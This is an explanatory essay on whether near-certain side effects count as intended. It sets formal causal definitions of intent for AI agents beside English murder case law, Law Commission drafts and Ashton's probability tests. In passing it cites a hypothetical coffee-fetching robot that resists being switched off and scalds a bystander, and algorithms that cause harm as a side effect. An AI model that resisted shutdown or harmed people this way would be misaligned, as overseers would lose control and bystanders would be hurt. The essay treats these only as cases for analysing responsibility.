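# Probability thresholds for counting near-certain side effects as intended

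## How formal definitions of intention leave side effects out

A probability threshold for intention is a rule that counts a side effect of an action as intended if the agent foresees it with high enough probability. The idea comes from criminal law, and some researchers have applied it to artificial agents because the usual formal definitions of intention for such agents leave side effects out. The stock example is a bomb on a plane. A 2015 report on offences against the person by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a version in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to make a fraudulent insurance claim. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will.

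In one sense he plainly does not intend to kill them. An agent has direct intent towards an outcome when it acts to bring that outcome about, either as an end or as a means to one. The deaths do not help this man, since the insurer pays for the plane. They are a side effect, an outcome that his action causes but that is neither his end nor a means to it. English law may still count the deaths as intended, under a further category called oblique intent. Most formal definitions written for artificial agents have no such category.

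*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that the concepts of deception, manipulation, harm and blame all build on intention. A side effect that a definition of intention excludes may therefore be excluded from those concepts too. The paper's definition is the most refined of three closely related ones. Under all three, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on whether it would still act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

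### The plane bomb as a causal model

Making that thought exact requires a model of what causes what. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, built one for the plane case. In this model, the man owns the plane, and his only alternative to bombing it is to go shopping.

A causal model consists of variables, equations that say how each variable depends on others, and probabilities for whatever the equations leave unexplained. Here the owner's decision is B, which is 1 if he plants the bomb and 0 if he does not. The other variables follow from it:

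- S (he goes shopping) is 1 exactly when B is 0.
- E (the plane explodes) is 1 when B is 1 and the bomb works.
- I (the insurer pays) is 1 when E is 1 and the insurer honours the claim.
- D (everyone on board dies) is 1 when E is 1 and the explosion leaves no survivors.

Ashton also gives the bomb's presence on board a variable of its own, but it merely copies B.

The equations do not determine whether the bomb works, whether the insurer pays the claim or whether anyone survives. A setting is one combination of answers to these three questions, so the model has eight settings. The setting and the owner's action together determine everything else. Ashton begins with the simplest distribution, which assigns all the probability to the setting in which the bomb works, the insurer pays and nobody survives.

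A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes. The owner observes nothing relevant beforehand, so his only policies are "bomb" and "shop". (If he could first check the insurer's accounts, "bomb unless the insurer is bankrupt" would be another.) A policy's expected utility is the sum of the agent's utilities in each setting, weighted by the setting's probability. Ashton assigns the owner a utility of 100 for the payout and 1 for the shopping trip, and specifies only that the deaths have negative utility. Suppose that utility is −10, a figure chosen here for illustration. Bombing then yields 100 − 10 = 90 and shopping yields 1, so an owner who maximises expected utility plants the bomb.

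The last concept needed is the intervention. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave every other equation unchanged. Suppose the owner goes shopping and an intervention sets E to 1. The plane explodes although nobody has put a bomb on it. Only variables downstream of E change in response, so the insurer pays and the passengers die, but the owner is still shopping. Learning that a plane has exploded is different, because it gives someone reason to suspect a bomb, whereas setting E to 1 leaves B unchanged.

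### The counterfactual test

In the first version that Ward and colleagues give, an agent intended an outcome of its action if it would do no worse by switching to a different action, supposing that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bombing the plane has a value of 90 for the owner, so an outcome of the bombing counts as intended if guaranteeing it would raise the value of the shopping trip to 90 or more.

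| Guarantee added to shopping | Worth of shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No |
| The payout | 1 + 100 = 101 | Yes |
| The explosion | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
| The deaths | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |
| The payout and the deaths | 1 + 100 − 10 = 91 | Yes |

If the owner already had the payout, he would have no reason to plant a bomb, so he intends the payout. He also intends the explosion, which has no value to him in itself, because it brings the payout. The test therefore counts means as well as ends as intended, which is a large part of its appeal for AI safety. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of a robot that resists attempts to switch it off while it is fetching coffee. Resisting is a step in its plan, so the robot intends it. If we add a bystander to the example, and the robot scalds them on its way back, knowing that it would, the scalding is a side effect.

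The deaths do not meet the definition of intended. Even if the passengers were going to die whatever the owner did, he would still want his 100, and he could not get it by shopping.

In the last row of the table, guaranteeing the payout and the deaths together also makes shopping good enough, so a careless definition would count both as intended. A definition can prevent this by requiring the intended set to be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing it could do without. The payout suffices alone, so the deaths are excluded. Ashton lists the payout, the explosion and the bomb's presence as one intended set, which is not strictly minimal, since any of them suffices alone. He partly concedes this in a footnote, but the deaths are excluded either way.

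The definition uses sets of outcomes because people act for several reasons at once. Ashton, adapting an example from an earlier paper, gives the owner two insurance policies. In constructed figures, each policy pays 100 and bombing now yields 190. If one payout were guaranteed whatever he did, shopping would yield only 101, and he would still plant the bomb to get the other. Under a test that considered outcomes one at a time, he would therefore intend neither. If both payouts were guaranteed, shopping would yield 201 and he would choose it instead. No smaller set of payouts is enough to change his choice, so he intends both.

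Ward and colleagues also specify the settings in which an agent intends an outcome. Suppose, in another constructed variant, that there is some chance of an engine fault that would blow up the plane whatever the owner did. In the settings with the fault, the insurer pays in any case, so guaranteeing the payout there adds nothing to the value of the shopping trip. The minimality requirement that excluded the deaths therefore excludes those settings too, and the owner intends the payout only in the settings where his bomb brings it about. More generally, they prove that under their definition an agent can intend only what it believes its decision can affect.

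With these pieces the full definition fits in a few lines. Let the agent follow policy π. It intends an outcome in a given setting if that outcome's variable belongs to some set of variables Y, with a set of settings W for each variable in Y, the given setting among those for the outcome, such that for some alternative policy π′

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y held, in the settings W, at its values under π)

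and no smaller Y and no smaller W would satisfy the inequality. EU stands for expected utility. For the payout in the original case the line reads 90 ≤ 101, and for the deaths it would have to read 90 ≤ −9.

A diagram of the model is sometimes enough to show that an outcome is not intended, without any arithmetic. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to the agent's utility. In their example of a side effect, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He does not care about the car, so no path leads from it to his utility, and he cannot intend its loss. The plane owner does care about the passengers, though their deaths count for only −10 in the owner's utility. The deaths therefore lie on such a path, and arithmetic is needed to show that they are not intended.

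This definition requires knowing what the agent believes and wants, which we usually don't know for a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When it was also told that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. They acknowledge that the inference assumes a lot, above all that the system adapts to such changes as a near-optimal agent would, and they think it unclear how far that is true of language models. The behavioural version still leaves out side effects, as the other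 version does. The plane owner would plant his bomb even if the passengers' deaths were already guaranteed, so the test does not count those deaths as intended.

### Two earlier versions

Much of this formalism, including the larger sets and the demand for minimality, comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper's definition first identifies the variables that the agent intends to affect, using the inequality above but with the guarantee in force in every setting. It then identifies the intended value of those variables, which must be the best for the agent among the values it thinks its action might produce. For the plane owner, the variable is the payout and the best value is that the insurer pays. As before, the definition does not count the deaths as intended.

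The second stage causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. If the insurer is equally likely to pay 100 or 150 (again a constructed variant), only 150 is the best possible value. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, the owner therefore does not intend to collect 100, although he would be glad to and the prospect is part of why he acts. They acknowledge the difficulty, remarking that one would rather say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot than that he intends to, and that with hopes it may make sense to include every reasonably good outcome. Ward and colleagues also object that the definition lets an agent intend things it cannot influence. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and profits most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot make the user fall asleep, but under the definition it intends the user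 to do so with the app running.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open which alternatives to compare the action with, and they show by example that this choice can change which effects count as intended. A man takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking a job at the same salary that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Ward and colleagues keep this feature. The plane owner has only one alternative, so the issue does not arise for him.

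The oldest of the three definitions tests for intention by removing outcomes instead of giving them for free. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) aims to model how ordinary people judge the intentions of others. Its definition starts with the "best foreseen outcome", the full course of events for which utility multiplied by probability is highest under the agent's best policy. The agent intends the smallest part of that outcome whose removal from the model would change the policy. Without the payout, bombing yields −10 and shopping yields 1, so the owner goes shopping. Removing the explosion also removes the payout and the deaths, so bombing yields 0 and he again goes shopping. Without the deaths, bombing yields 100, so he still bombs. The definition therefore counts the payout and the explosion as intended,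 but not the deaths.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues developed their account on trolley problems, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track with one person on it. The agent would throw the switch even if the one person were not there, so that person's death is a side effect. This agrees with how the case is usually read, which is a reason to take the verdict on the plane seriously. The definitions apply to the plane's owner in the same way as to someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, so the verdict on him is not an oversight.

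### How the probability of the deaths cancels out

The deaths have been certain so far, but they could instead have any probability q between 0 and 1 once the plane explodes. Bombing is then worth 100 − 10q. Shopping, with the deaths guaranteed in exactly those settings where the bomb would have caused them, is worth 1 − 10q. The deaths pass the test on their own only if shopping is worth at least as much as bombing. The 10q cancels, so this would require 1 to be at least as large as 100. The deaths therefore fail the test at every value of q, whether the plane is full of parachutists with a good chance of getting out or nobody on board could escape.

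Putting the deaths into a larger set does not make them intended. In this model the deaths only lower the owner's utility, so adding them to a set of guarantees can never make shopping more attractive. Any set that suffices with the deaths also suffices without them, so the minimality requirement excludes them. How much the owner minds the deaths does not matter either. If he valued them at −98, nearly as bad as the money is good, bombing would still be worth 2, one more than shopping, and he would still not intend the deaths.

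The verdict does change if the owner wants the passengers dead. Suppose that he has an enemy on board and that the deaths are worth +10 to him, another constructed figure. Bombing is then worth 110. Shopping would be worth 101 with the payout alone, 11 with the deaths alone, and 111 with both, so it beats bombing only with both. He now counts as intending the deaths, although the bomb, the passengers and the probability that they die are unchanged.

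Probability enters these definitions through the expected utilities, which help determine whether the owner plants the bomb. If the deaths were worth −200 to him, he would plant it only if he put their chance below about one half. But once he has planted it, their probability does not help determine whether he intended them. An outcome he aims at can also be intended even if it is unlikely. Suppose the bomb works one time in fifty. Bombing is then worth 1.8, still better than shopping, but shopping would be worth 3 if the payout were guaranteed in the one setting where the bomb works. He therefore intends the payout, which he has a 2% chance of getting, but not the deaths, which he regards as certain to follow if the bomb goes off. Ward and colleagues accept both results. They write that a directly intended outcome may have any probability above zero, and they name the plane bomb as a case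 of indirect intent, which their definition does not set out to capture.

A near-certain side effect can count as intended if the model combines it with an intended effect in a single variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley problem in which the side track loops back, so that the trolley spares the five people only because it hits the one. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Likewise, if the plane model has one variable, "the plane explodes and kills everyone on board", in place of E and D, guaranteeing it makes shopping worth 91, so the owner intends to kill his passengers. In Ashton's starting case, where every explosion is fatal, bombing and shopping have the same outcomes in both models, which differ only in whether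 an explosion with survivors is possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the single variable for an agent who cannot imagine one event without the other. The choice of variables then depends on what the agent can imagine, so an owner who can imagine a lone survivor does not count as intending the deaths, however unlikely he knows survival to be.

There are good reasons for keeping probability out of a definition of intention. Ward and colleagues borrow Ashton's example of a robot surgeon whose patient has a brain tumour. The patient is sure to die without an operation and will probably die with one. If the patient dies on the table, the robot foresaw a likely death and brought it about, but it would be perverse to say that it intended the death. A definition based on what the agent was trying to do gets this right. Ashton's reply concerns the plane. He argues that if only direct intent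 counted, anyone accused of a crime could say that they were aiming at something else and that the criminal part was a side effect. The plane's owner could truthfully say this about the passengers' deaths. On all three definitions, neither knowing that the passengers would die nor believing that they would probably be fine has any bearing on what he intended.

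## The rule of virtual certainty in criminal law

English courts have long dealt with people in the position of the plane's owner. Murder in England and Wales requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The owner would not be a murderer if only direct intent counted. But if awareness of any risk were enough, murder would absorb much of manslaughter, the lesser offence, which includes killing by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. The courts took nearly forty years to decide how probable a death must seem to the killer before the law can treat it as intended.

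### From "highly probable" to "virtually certain"

English courts first set a low threshold. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it was enough for murder that the driver foresaw death or serious injury as likely. It also held that the law would treat him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this second ruling in 1967, and since then courts have asked what the defendant personally foresaw.

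The defendant in *Hyam v DPP* (1974) set fire to a rival's house at night after making sure that her former lover was not inside. Two of the rival's children died. The defendant said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge told the jury that she had the necessary intent if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable, and the House of Lords upheld her conviction by three votes to two. The three judges in the majority disagreed on the test. One accepted "highly probable", another thought that probability was enough, and the third thought it enough that she realised there was a serious risk. In the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn wrote that *Hyam* left the law of murder in disarray.

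The House of Lords narrowed the test in *R v Moloney* (1985). A young soldier and his stepfather, both drunk after a family party, had competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and the soldier fired, killing his stepfather from about six feet away. He said he had not aimed the gun and never thought anyone would be hurt. The trial judge had told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen. The House of Lords rejected that direction and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

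Lord Bridge, who gave the leading judgment, thought that degrees of foresight were irrelevant in this case. If the soldier realised that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head, he plainly intended to kill him, and if he did not realise it, he foresaw nothing. For the rare cases in which foresight matters, Lord Bridge required a foreseen probability "little short of overwhelming". But he also suggested that judges should ask juries whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. This wording soon caused trouble, because a result can be a natural consequence of an act without being at all likely.

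In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, killing the driver. The miners said they had meant only to block the road and frighten their colleague, but a jury that had heard the "natural consequence" questions convicted them of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords agreed that the questions were misleading because they left out probability. Lord Scarman wanted judges to explain to juries why probability matters without naming a particular level. Lord Steyn later pointed out that this left a judge with no good answer if a jury asked whether "highly probable" was enough.

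The Court of Appeal gave an answer in *R v Nedrick* (1986), whose facts closely resembled those of *Hyam*. A man had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The trial judge had again spoken of high probability. Lord Lane replaced this with a model direction, under which a jury may infer the necessary intention only if it is sure of two points. The defendant's conduct must have made death or serious injury a "virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)", and he must have realised that it did. Because of the words in brackets, the plane's owner cannot rely on the bare possibility of a miraculous escape. The courts have never given "virtual certainty" a numerical value.

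The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Woollin*. A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The judge at first followed *Nedrick*, but the next day he told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. They replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

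Lord Steyn accepted that so high a threshold could exclude some killings from murder. For example, a terrorist might plant a bomb, give a warning in time to clear the area, and kill a member of the bomb disposal team. According to Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Lord Bridge had assumed in *Moloney* that this was murder. Lord Steyn thought it might not be, since the terrorist may not have foreseen the death as virtually certain. This did not trouble him much, because a court can also impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

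### Two readings of *Woollin*

The judges in *Woollin* held that a defendant who did not aim at death or serious injury can be convicted of murder only if he foresaw one of those results as virtually certain. They were less clear about how that foresight relates to intention. On the definitional reading, foreseeing a result as virtually certain counts as intending it. On the evidential reading, such foresight is evidence from which a jury may, but need not, find that the defendant intended the result.

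Both readings have support in the judgment. Lord Steyn stated the definitional reading explicitly when he wrote that the effect of Lord Lane's direction was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The direction itself is weaker. Jurors are not entitled to find intention unless they are sure of the two points, but they are not obliged to find it if they are sure. Lord Steyn changed "infer" to "find", which removed the suggestion that intention was something beyond the foresight. But he also approved of telling juries that the decision was theirs, on all the evidence.

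The uncertainty goes back to *Moloney*. Lord Hailsham hoped that the House of Lords would never again have to decide that foresight and intention are different things, and wanted foresight to remain a matter of evidence for the jury. Lord Bridge gave the example of a man so anxious to leave London that he boards a plane to Manchester, a city he would rather avoid. He thought the man clearly intends to travel to Manchester. Duff replies that this is not what "intend" ordinarily means if the man simply took the first plane available, since his plan would not have failed had the plane landed at Luton instead. Duff accepts at most that the man travels to Manchester intentionally, because he has a reason not to go there and goes anyway.

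The Court of Appeal took the evidential reading in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The Law Commission's consultation paper *A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005) also describes the common law as permitting, but not requiring, juries to find intention in such cases. The Commission offered two alternative models for reform. The first would have defined intention by statute, adopting the definitional reading. The second would have codified the existing law, leaving the jury what the Commission called "moral elbow-room".

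The two readings give different results when someone foresees a terrible outcome but acts for a good reason. The Commission mentions Dr Adams, who was tried for murder in 1957 after giving a patient drugs to relieve pain. Suppose such a doctor knows the drugs are virtually certain to shorten the patient's life. On the definitional reading, he intends to kill and needs a separate defence to be acquitted. On the evidential reading, a jury can acquit him by finding that he did not intend the death. The jury acquitted Adams, and the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth cited the case, among others, as a reason to doubt that foresight of virtual certainty always amounts to intention.

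The evidential reading also has a difficulty, which the Commission acknowledges. Judges tell juries not to confuse motive with intention. If jurors must set aside the doctor's reason for giving the drugs, it is hard to see on what basis they could conclude that he did not intend a death he knew was coming. Two juries might also reach opposite verdicts on the same facts without either having made a mistake. Therefore, if a rule for artificial agents is to give one verdict for each case, as Ashton's formal tests do, it has to follow the definitional reading, with any leniency written in as an exception.

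English law may be moving away from degrees of foresight, at least for accomplices. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court abolished a doctrine under which someone who joined in one crime could be convicted of a second crime committed by his partner merely because he had foreseen it. The prosecution must now show that he intended to assist or encourage the second crime. Krebs (2018) argues in *Oblique intent, foresight and authorisation* that this is a first step towards a law in which intention depends on whether the accused endorsed the result. Under such a law, a court could not judge the plane's owner by the probability of the deaths alone.

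### Knowledge as a separate category

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adapted, avoids the dispute by making near-certain foresight a separate level of fault, one of four. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the wording of the top two. A person causes a result purposely if it is "his conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he realises it is "practically certain that his conduct will cause such a result". Under this scheme, the plane's owner destroys the plane purposely and kills the passengers knowingly.

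Each offence can then specify which level it requires, so nobody has to decide whether knowledge is a kind of intention. An offence covers the owner if it requires only knowledge, but not if it requires purpose. People disagree about whether this separation or a single wider concept of intention works better for artificial agents.

German law also separates the categories, but it calls all of them intent, and the lowest requires much less than certainty. The Law Commission gives an example of each of the two categories other than purpose. In one, a man burns down his farm for the insurance, knowing that his paralysed grandmother is upstairs. He is fond of her and regrets that she will die, but he is sure that she will. This is intent in the second degree. In the other example, two robbers strangle a man with a belt to stop him fighting back, realising that he might die and accepting it. This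 is intent in the third degree, which requires only that a person foresees a death as possible and accepts it. In England, a death that was only possible or probable would not meet the *Woollin* test.

### The unreliable bomb

Read literally, the American definition of knowledge has a gap, because it requires the defendant to be aware that his conduct *will* cause the result. Suppose that the plane's owner plants a type of bomb that fails half the time, and that nobody could survive an explosion. The probability that the passengers will die is one half, which is far below practical certainty. If the bomb goes off and kills them all, he can say that he did not know it would. An owner with a dependable bomb cannot say this, although he is no more willing to kill.

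The Law Commission's draft criminal code of 1989 had the same gap. Under clause 18, a person intends a result if he acts in order to bring it about or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The criminal law scholar J. C. Smith pointed out in 1990 that the definition does not cover someone who is unsure whether his main purpose will succeed. The Commission later discussed his objection using the example of a bomb with a 50% failure rate, and observed that everyone seems to agree the bomber intends to kill the crew.

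The Commission's 1993 draft bill therefore changed the test. Under the new wording, a person intends a side effect if he knows that it would ordinarily follow "if he were to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". The owner's purpose is to collect the insurance money by destroying the plane. He can succeed only if the bomb goes off, and if it does, everyone dies. So the deaths are certain if he succeeds, however unreliable the bomb is. An alternative wording the Commission put forward in 2015, which Ashton quotes, similarly requires the defendant to realise that the result is certain if he does what he is "set upon doing".

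The condition that the actor succeeds in his purpose can also make a definition of intention too narrow. In a hypothetical case, a thief sets a charge to open a safe, knowing that it will almost certainly bring the ceiling down on a guard in the next room. He will succeed only in the unlikely event that the charge opens the safe cleanly, which would leave the guard unhurt. Under the 1993 wording, he therefore does not intend to injure the guard, even though he knew the injury was almost certain.

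The definition that the Law Commission put out for consultation in 2005 would cover both the bomber and the thief. Under that definition, a person intends a side effect if he knows either that it is virtually certain to occur or that it would be virtually certain to occur if he succeeded in his purpose.

### Results the agent is trying to avoid

Smith also objected to the 1989 draft on the ground that someone may know a result is virtually certain even when the whole purpose of his action is to avoid it, and it makes little sense to say that he intends that result. The standard illustration is a case that Lord Goff put to the House of Lords. A father is trapped in the attic of a burning house with his two small daughters. He concludes that they will all burn to death unless they jump, though he realises that jumping is likely to injure them badly. The girls are too frightened to jump, so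 he throws one to the crowd below, and jumps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies of her injuries.

To illustrate Smith's point, suppose the window is so high that the father knows the fall is virtually certain to kill her. He throws her because a slight chance of survival is better than none. He intends her death under the 1989 draft but not under the 1993 draft, because she will live if he achieves his purpose. The Law Commission noted that the phrase it had added to deal with unreliable bombs would also protect him.

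The 2005 definition, which restored the unconditional test as an alternative, exposed the father again. The Commission therefore added a proviso that a person does not intend any result that it was his "specific purpose to avoid". The three versions give these verdicts on whether the side effect is intended:

| Side effect | 1989 draft | 1993 draft | 2005 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers' deaths, reliable bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
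| Passengers' deaths, bomb that fails half the time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guard's injury, failed attempt on the safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Daughter's death, thrown from the fire | Yes | No | No |

Regret is not enough for the exception to apply. The German arsonist would much rather his grandmother lived, but he does not set the fire in order to save her. Hiding parachutes on board would not help the plane's owner either. He might then have some purpose of avoiding deaths, but it would not be his purpose in planting the bomb. The robot surgeon would be covered even if the operation were almost certain to kill, because it operates to prevent the patient's death.

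The exception works better when the father foresees death than when he foresees injury. In Lord Goff's version, he foresees serious injury, and an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder in England. If he foresees broken bones as virtually certain, they will occur even if he saves his daughter's life, so he intends them under the 1993 wording. The 2005 proviso helps him only if avoiding serious injury was also his purpose. Arguably it was, since burning is a serious injury too, but the fall will still injure her. If that argument fails, he needs a defence based on the emergency.

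### The review of 2025 and 2026

Parliament has not enacted any of these drafts as the definition of intention for murder, which still comes from the courts. The government decided not to implement the Law Commission's 2006 recommendations on homicide offences, but in December 2024 it asked the Commission to look at the subject again. *Homicide law* (2025), the Commission's call for evidence published that August, took no position on reform. According to the New Law Journal (2025), it invited views on the fault element of murder, which is intention.

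The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) provisionally proposes splitting murder in two. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill and would carry a mandatory life sentence. Second-degree murder would require an intention to cause serious injury, and judges could impose a shorter sentence. At present, a defendant who foresaw death as virtually certain and one who foresaw only serious injury can both be guilty of murder. Under the proposal, whether someone like the plane's owner had to receive a life sentence could depend on whether near-certain side effects count as intended.

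The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. The Law Commission expects to publish a further paper on defences and sentencing in summer 2027 and its final report in 2028, according to its project web page, *Law of homicide*.

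## Ashton's two probability tests

The Law Commission's 2005 proposal covered side effects that the agent knew to be virtually certain, and those that would be virtually certain if the agent achieved its purpose. Hal Ashton's two 2021 papers contain a rule with the same structure for artificial agents. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* states the rule in words, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* expresses it as inequalities. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do something criminal as a side effect than to aim at it, because an algorithm with a single goal and no common sense may pursue a policy that any person would reject as unforgivable.

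### The definition in words

Under Ashton's verbal definition, an agent obliquely intends a result X = x through an action a if two conditions hold:

1. The agent directly intends some result Y = y through a.
2. When it acts, the agent regards at least one of these as almost certain: that a also causes X = x, or that a and Y = y together cause X = x.

Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values. For the plane's owner, a is planting the bomb, Y is whether the bomb destroys the plane, and X is whether the passengers die. The first alternative in condition 2, the action test, uses the probability of the side effect given the action. The second, the success test, uses its probability given both the action and that the agent achieves its aim. A side effect counts as intended if it passes either test.

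The definition applies only to agents that have preferences about the future and use their own causal model to predict the results of their actions. An algorithm in early training hardly qualifies, because it tries actions at random to learn what they do, not to obtain a particular result. But the agent does not have to want the side effect. In Ashton's view, someone who goes to the dentist to have a rotten tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain, even if they dread it.

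### The definition in symbols

The companion paper replaces "almost certain" with a threshold C, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Ashton does not choose a value, so the examples below use 0.95 purely for illustration. With the letters of the verbal definition, the action test for a causal model is

Σ P(M, u) · 1[(M, u) ⊨ (A ← a)(X = x)] > C

and the success test is

Σ P(M, u) · 1[(M, u) ⊨ (A ← a)(X = x, Y = y)] ÷ Σ P(M, u) · 1[(M, u) ⊨ (A ← a)(Y = y)] > C

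| Symbol | Meaning | In the plane case |
|---|---|---|
| M | The causal model | The equations for the bomb, the explosion, the payout and the deaths |
| u | A setting | Whether the bomb works, the insurer pays and anyone survives |
| P(M, u) | The probability the agent gives to that setting | The owner's own estimate |
| A ← a | An intervention that sets the action A to a | The owner plants the bomb |
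| X = x | The possible side effect | Everyone on board dies |
| Y = y | What the agent directly intends | The payout, with the explosion as a means |
| ⊨ | "Makes it true that" | |
| 1[…] | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, 0 if it is false | |
| Σ | Add up over all settings | |

The action test adds up the probabilities of all the settings in which the side effect happens once the agent has acted. The success test considers only the settings in which the agent gets what it intends, and calculates what share of their total probability belongs to settings with the side effect.

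In the plane model, let p be the probability that the bomb works and q the probability that an explosion kills everyone. The action test compares pq with C, and the success test compares q with C. (The probability that the insurer pays is in both the numerator and the denominator of the success test, so it cancels.) Unlike in the definitions of direct intent, q does not cancel, so a plane full of parachutists can get a different verdict. If they have an even chance of getting out, q is 0.5 and their deaths fail both tests.

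Neither inequality contains the agent's utility for the side effect. Ashton presents this as a practical advantage, saying that the definitions do not require knowledge of the agent's utility function. This is nearly right for the action test, which requires knowing only that the agent intends something. The success test requires knowing what the agent intends, which depends on the agent's utilities under the definitions Ashton is extending. A court or an engineer who cannot work out a system's aims can therefore apply only the action test.

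### The version for influence diagrams

Ashton also gives a version for influence diagrams, the kind of model that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use. An influence diagram has nodes for decisions, chance events and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. In the same letters as before, the side effect counts if either of these holds:

P(X = x) = P(X = x | pa(X), π) · Π P(Z | pa(Z), π) > C

P(X = x | Y = y) > C

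The vertical bar means "given", and π is the agent's policy. The parents of X, written pa(X), are the nodes with an arrow directly into X. Π is a product over every node Z upstream of X. As printed, this product is the probability of the side effect together with one particular combination of upstream events. If several combinations could kill the passengers, P(X = x) would be the sum of the products for all of them. Only one combination does in the plane example, so the formula gives the right number. π does not appear in the second inequality, but the inequality still depends on a policy, because nodes downstream of a decision have no probabilities until a policy fixes that decision.

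This version conditions on a single intended result, whereas the version for causal models appears to condition on everything the agent intends. The difference matters for agents who are likely to fail. In the earlier example, a thief's explosive charge will probably bring the ceiling down on a guard, and the thief gets the money only if the safe opens cleanly. With invented figures, the charge goes off half the time. When it does, it injures the guard in 98% of cases and opens the safe cleanly, leaving the guard unhurt, in the other 2%. The probability of injury is 0.49 given the action and zero given that the thief gets the money, so the injury fails both tests for causal models. But the thief also intends the charge to go off, as a means. Given that it does, the probability of injury is 0.98, so the influence-diagram version counts the injury as intended. The verbal definition also counts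 it, because it too requires only *some* intended result.

### Unreliable, dud and fake bombs

Ashton's main illustration of the success test is a bomb that explodes with probability 0.015. On the earlier figures, the owner still has reason to plant it, since planting it is worth 0.015 × 90 = 1.35 and shopping is worth only 1. As before, the insurer always pays after an explosion and nobody survives one, so only two settings have nonzero probability, one where the bomb works (0.015) and one where it does not (0.985).

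The action test gives the deaths a probability of 0.015, far below any plausible threshold. The success test counts only the setting in which the bomb works. Everyone dies in that setting, so the fraction is 0.015 ÷ 0.015 = 1, and the deaths pass the test however high C is.

This follows the Law Commission's 1993 answer to unreliable bombs. To show why a low chance of success should not excuse an agent, Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss. If the law excused him when he hit, people could attempt killings with impunity as long as they were unlikely to succeed.

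In the verbal paper, the bomb explodes with an unspecified probability p, and Ashton says the deaths are not an almost certain consequence of planting it because p is less than 1. This conclusion holds if the bomb is clearly unreliable, but p being less than 1 is not quite enough to establish it. If p were 0.99, the deaths would also pass the action test at any threshold below 0.99.

Two further cases show that the tests apply at the time of the act and from the owner's point of view. In the first, the bomb is a dud and the police arrest the owner. Nobody has died, but his state of mind when he planted the bomb was the same as if it had gone off, so Ashton concludes that he obliquely attempted murder. In the second, a law-enforcement agency has sold him a fake that could never explode. The true value of p is zero, but his own estimate is above zero, and Ashton reaches the same conclusion.

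The fake bomb shows why the formulas need the agent's probabilities rather than the true ones. The owner does not succeed in any setting under the true probabilities, so the success test would divide zero by zero, whereas the fraction is 1 under his own. If he learned that the bomb was fake, he would have no reason to plant it for the money, and there would be no intended result for the deaths to accompany.

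Beliefs can also clear an agent of intent. In a constructed variant, the owner sincerely but wrongly believes the plane will fly empty on autopilot. His bomb kills everyone on board, but he gave their deaths a probability of zero, so the deaths fail both tests. He may still be reckless or negligent for not checking.

### Keeping aims separate from side effects

The formal definition for causal models also requires that no variable belong to both the intended group and the obliquely intended group. According to Ashton, this ensures that an obliquely intended result is never also a directly intended result or the negation of one.

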